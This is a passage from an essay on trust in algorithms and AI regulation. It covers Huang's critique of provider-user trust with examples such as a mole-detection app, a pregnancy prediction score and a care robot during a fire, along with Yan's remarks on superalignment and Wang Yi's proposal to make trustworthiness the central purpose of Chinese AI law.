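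Huang also criticises the theory of encapsulated interest, because a provider can make a user's interests part of its own and still sacrifice the user's larger interests. For example, the mole app's owners may encourage users to worry about every freckle so that they keep returning. To the extent that Song and Yan rely on Hardin, they need to answer this objection. Their best answer is probably that the law should protect users where their interests diverge from the provider's.

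Goodwill does not solve the problem either. Huang gives the example of a shop that uses a "pregnancy prediction score" to stop certain customers from buying alcohol. The shop may mean well, but its customers could still resent the interference. Huang wants the law to hold providers to a standard of fairness and reciprocity. Under that standard, the shop could warn customers who had agreed to this, but it could not refuse to serve them.

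Keeping to the exact terms of a promise can also be wrong. In another of Huang's examples, a care robot is assigned to keep a person with Alzheimer's disease indoors. If a fire breaks out, a trustworthy robot would help the person escape.

This is a small case of value alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. Yan gave a talk on "superalignment", the alignment of AI that is more capable than people. According to Fudan University, she asked how and to what extent people should align with such systems, and she identified four ways alignment fails, including defects in training. The university summed up her approach as a dynamic alliance instead of a rigid equation. An instruction to keep the door shut whatever happens would be rigid. An alliance can adapt to a fire, but people need good reason to trust the robot's judgment when it departs from its instructions.

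Few users can judge an algorithm's ability and intentions for themselves. Huang thinks that users cannot be expected to gather all the evidence, but that an expert's recommendation is a good reason for trust only if it rests on such evidence. A dermatologist who has studied the mole app's errors can give the woman a good reason to trust it, while one who only appears in its advertisements cannot. Huang would therefore require providers to give users simple access to direct evidence, and to offer outside audits and expert scrutiny where users cannot reasonably assess that evidence.

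Treating trust as a relation between provider and user leaves out many people whom algorithms affect. The insurer used the model that rejected the carers, who had never asked for its services. Because Song and Yan are concerned with trust throughout public and private life, they can include such people more easily. But they would need to say what the insurer and the model's builder owe to people who never chose to trust either.

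### Trustworthiness as the purpose of AI law

In *Reconstructing Legislative Purposes and Normative Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026), Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes making trustworthiness the central aim of Chinese AI law. Wang Yi thinks lawmakers are stuck trying to balance efficiency, safety and innovation. Critics complain that the European Union's strict rules make innovation harder for small companies, and that looser American regulation invites data abuse and discrimination. Wang Yi adds that China has scattered its rules across different areas of law, leaving gaps in some places and duplication in others.

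Wang Yi proposes a dedicated AI law as the remedy. Trustworthiness would be the purpose that coordinates the other values, rather than a fourth value to weigh against them. Wang Yi argues that law already builds social trust by defining rights and duties and providing remedies, so that people know what to expect. The new law would cover the trustworthiness of algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance. These closely match what the woman with the mole has to trust. The proposal is a legal parallel to Yan's emphasis on trust, though Wang Yi starts from a problem in legislation.

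More law will not necessarily produce more trust. Huang observes that society has spent heavily on technology to prevent and detect breaches of trust, while distrust has continued to spread. He warns against regulating too much as well as too little.

Making trustworthiness the central aim also leaves some hard choices. The mole app's makers might have to choose between releasing it now and spending another year testing it on dark skin. An early release would find some cancers sooner but miss others, and the aim of trustworthiness doesn't determine how long to wait. But it does suggest judging a release date by whether patients with dark skin would still accept it if they knew how often the app was wrong about people like them.
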